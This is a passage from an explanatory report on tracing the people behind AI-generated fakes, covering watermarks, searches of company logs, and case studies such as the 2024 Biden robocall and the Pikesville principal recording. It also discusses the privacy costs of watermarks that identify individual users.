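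The written replies did not consistently make participants doubt the story, so some may have wanted an excuse to stay loyal more than a reason to disbelieve it. Calling the story misinformation worked better than apologising or saying nothing, but it had no clear advantage over a plain denial, so the dividend may depend less on AI than its name suggests.

None of the five experiments tested audio alone, although many disputed leaks are audio recordings. A recording is more direct evidence than a written report but gives the public less to examine than a video, so the benefit of denying one may fall between the two. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate what politicians gained from a false denial, but this requires a fact-checker who can reach a verdict. Newsrooms could cite three analyses that contradicted Thiaga Rajan's denial of the clear clip, but they had nothing comparable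 for the noisy one.

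## Finding the person behind an output

Voters may only need to know that an output is fake, but police, courts and employers often need to know who made it. The marks that AI companies add today usually identify only the company. Claude's text watermark contains no information about the user, and Anthropic says the same of the signed metadata on Claude's image files. Rijo reports that OpenAI's text detector shows only whether OpenAI's watermark is present, and doesn't reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation. An investigator needs other records to identify the person.

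### Searching a company's logs

When someone uses a chatbot through an account, the company can log the prompt, the answer, the time and the account. The account may be linked to a phone number or a payment card, and a court can order the phone company or bank to name the holder. A European Commission study lists logging as one of five ways to mark or detect AI text.

AI companies don't keep chat logs forever. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic would keep chats for five years if the user allowed training on them, and otherwise for 30 days. A careful fraudster would presumably refuse, and the 30 days start when the model writes the text, not when a victim notices it.

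The company also has to find the right entry, which is harder if someone has reworded the text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching by content. In one version, the company turns every output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the suspect text, y, and compares y with each stored output, yᵢ:

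score = maximum over i of (y · yᵢ) / (|y| |yᵢ|)

An exact copy scores 1. If the best score exceeds a threshold, the company treats the text as its own model's output. A second version, which uses a standard search-engine method based on shared words, worked better.

The word-based search found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, with 15 million stored outputs and a 1% false positive rate. In a smaller test, it found 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased answers from one model, while a green-list watermark detector found 55.8%. The search needs passages of about 50 tokens to work well. At 20 tokens, it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases.

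Real logs are much larger. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT received two billion visits a month in 2023, and that storing the answers would take only about five terabytes. Accuracy is a greater worry than storage, because detection on the Wikipedia passages fell from 90.0% to 80.4% as the collection grew from one million outputs to 15 million. If it kept falling by the same amount with each doubling, it would be about 63% at two billion. An investigator can narrow the search by date, for example to the weeks between when an essay was assigned and when it was due.

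Repeated rewriting also makes AI-generated text harder to detect. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a result in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut detection by 75%, though it is unclear whether the texts kept their meaning.

Krishna and colleagues' detector returns only yes or no, to protect other users. But the company could look up the account behind a match, which would guard against one kind of false accusation. A malicious teacher could have a chatbot paraphrase a student's essay to create a match, a trick that Sadasivan and colleagues tested. The full log would show that the request came from the teacher's account after the student handed in the essay.

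A similar search might work for cloned speech. If someone typed a script into a voice generator, the company that runs it could transcribe the suspect recording and look for the same words among its stored scripts. A phone line that destroys an audio watermark usually leaves the words intelligible. The search wouldn't work if the forger spoke the words and used software to convert the voice, because there would be no script to find.

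### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Fortune (2024) reported that the caller ID showed a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the call.

Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, told the man who made the audio that nobody could trace them because the number was false. He was wrong. A caller can falsify the number on the screen, but each phone company still knows which company passed it the call. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the US communications regulator fined Kramer $6 million, shows how investigators worked backwards:

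| Source of the evidence | What it established |
|---|---|
| The phone industry's traceback group, January 31 | Lingo Telecom had put a number of the calls onto the network, and had received them from Life Corp. |
| Life Corp., February 7 | Voice Broadcasting, a related company, had sent 9,581 calls for its client, Kramer |
| Kramer's emails to Voice Broadcasting | He had supplied the recording, the list of voters and the false number |
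| The audio's maker, February 23 | He had cloned the voice for Kramer with ElevenLabs' software |
| Kramer, February 26 | He admitted responsibility |

The decisive evidence was the telephone routing, which led to Kramer 17 days after the calls and 16 days before the maker, a New Orleans magician, spoke publicly. The emails then ruled out that someone had merely used Kramer's name, because they contained detailed instructions, including the hour the calls should start.

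Identifying the magician took different evidence. ElevenLabs' own detector had found it very likely that the audio came from its software, as GIJN notes, but that didn't show which of the company's many customers had made it. The magician told NBC News about his role, and other evidence supported his account. Kramer had emailed him the script at 8:57 a.m. on January 20 and received two versions of the audio by 10:13. Payment records showed that Kramer's father had sent the magician $150. Kramer had asked him to delete their emails, but investigators also obtained copies from Kramer.

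How long a company keeps its logs also matters. The magician came forward 34 days after making the audio. If ElevenLabs had kept its records for only 30 days, they would have been gone by then, although investigators who had Kramer's name on February 7 could still have requested them in time.

Identifying Kramer as the person behind the calls didn't settle whether he had committed a crime. New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. He had not denied arranging the calls, but his lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it.

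### The school principal in Maryland

The same month, people shared a recording in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats and went on leave. Police charged the school's athletic director in April 2024.

Forensic analysts found signs that the recording contained AI-generated speech and that someone had added background noise. That helped clear the principal but didn't show who had framed him. To find that person, police traced the email in which staff members first received the recording. It came from an anonymous Google account, but according to the charging documents, the account's recovery phone number belonged to the athletic director. Police also said that he had used the school's network to search for AI tools and had a motive, because the principal had been investigating him over a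 payment of school money.

The account record was the decisive evidence here. Many employees might have searched for AI tools or resented the principal, but few would have had a phone tied to the sender's account. In 2025 the athletic director entered an Alford plea, which means he didn't admit guilt but accepted that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict him. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

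### The false Marco Rubio

In June 2025 someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left at least two of them AI-generated voice messages imitating Rubio. The State Department warned diplomats about the campaign in a cable dated July 3 that named no culprit. Officials said they did not know who was responsible.

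Rubio's office could easily debunk the messages because it knew he had not sent them, but tracing them was much harder. Signal can't read its users' encrypted messages, and it says it stores little more about a user than when the account was created and last connected. There was also no commercial robocaller with a client's instructions on file. The phone number used to register the account is a possible lead, but a forger can register with a disposable one. An impostor who contacts five people also leaves far fewer records than one who hires a company to call thousands.

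### Models run at home

A forger who runs an open-weight model on a home computer avoids both marks and company logs. No company has an account, a payment for the output or a stored copy to search. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't work in this case. A website may have a record of who downloaded the model, but for a popular model it could list many thousands of people, nearly all of them innocent.

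A forger still has to deliver the fake, and delivery can leave records. If the magician had cloned Biden's voice on his own laptop, investigators would have lost the link to ElevenLabs, but the phone companies' records would still have led them to Kramer. The Maryland case also depended on an email account, not on the tool that made the voice. Open-weight models therefore protect a forger most when the delivery also leaves few records, as in the Rubio case.

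### Should a mark identify the user?

A company could put an account number into its watermark and keep the list of account holders secret. If it received a court order, it would read the number and look up the name. The main advantage over a log of conversations is that the mark stays with the content, so it might still work years after the company had deleted the conversation. The company also wouldn't need to store everybody's conversations to trace a few.

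An image watermark can hold a different number for each user. Thirty bits are enough to number a billion users, and SynthID-O's payload has 136 bits, which leaves over 100 for correcting errors.

Text has much less room. Suppose each user had a separate key, and the company tested a suspect passage against all of them. With a 1% false positive rate per key and a billion users, a text that no user had generated would match about ten million of them. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, the company would need a far stricter threshold, and so a longer text. If a 200-token passage gives an 80% detection rate for a single key, as in OpenAI's test on psychology passages, a normal approximation gives these lengths for the same detection rate:

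| Number of users | False positive rate allowed per key | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 520 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | about 830 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | about 1,130 |

These lengths are probably too short, because real scores may not follow the normal curve so far from the average. If someone edited the text by replacing a quarter of the words at random, a mark with a four-token window would need about 18 times as much text, or some 20,000 tokens for a billion users. User marks could therefore identify the source of a long, unedited report, but hardly ever the source of a social media post.

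The most obvious objection to putting an account number in the text is privacy. People ask chatbots to help with medical letters and complaints about their employers, and the number would make all of these traceable, including the harmless majority. Supporters can reply that the company already knows who its users are, and that the number can't identify anyone without the company's list. But a mark in a published text can't be recalled, and it may still be there after the company's logs have expired. Even without the list, anyone who could read the numbers could tell that the same person had written a signed letter and an anonymous one. The company could prevent this by using a new number for each conversation, but then it would have to keep a much longer list.

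Searching logs creates a privacy risk because people could submit guesses to find out what others had written. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users, such as teachers, and capping the number of searches. They also argue that detection could justify temporarily overriding a user's right under European law to have data deleted. This is a proposal by computer scientists, not a legal ruling, and it would weaken everyone's protection to catch a few people.

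User marks also threaten anonymous speech. A worker who exposes fraud may ask a chatbot to rewrite her account so that her boss won't recognise her style, and the mark would then identify her more reliably than her style could. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, so a US law requiring user marks could face a similar challenge, though the ruling wouldn't stop a company from adding them voluntarily. Courts could refuse to unmask people who have done nothing unlawful, but that protects her only where courts are independent and the company's list never leaks. She could also use an unmarked model, but so could a forger, who is more likely to know about the mark, so the burden would fall mainly on people who had no reason to think about it.

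Finally, a correct mark can lead to the wrong person. It identifies an account, which a relative may share or a thief may have taken over. Someone could also copy an innocent user's marked text into a fraudulent message, or alter a few words to make it defamatory. Phone numbers and email accounts have the same weakness and police use them anyway, but in the Biden case investigators could check the phone companies' answers against emails and payments. A user mark would also need to be checked against other evidence. An accused person would need a way to challenge it, which today's restricted text detectors don't provide.
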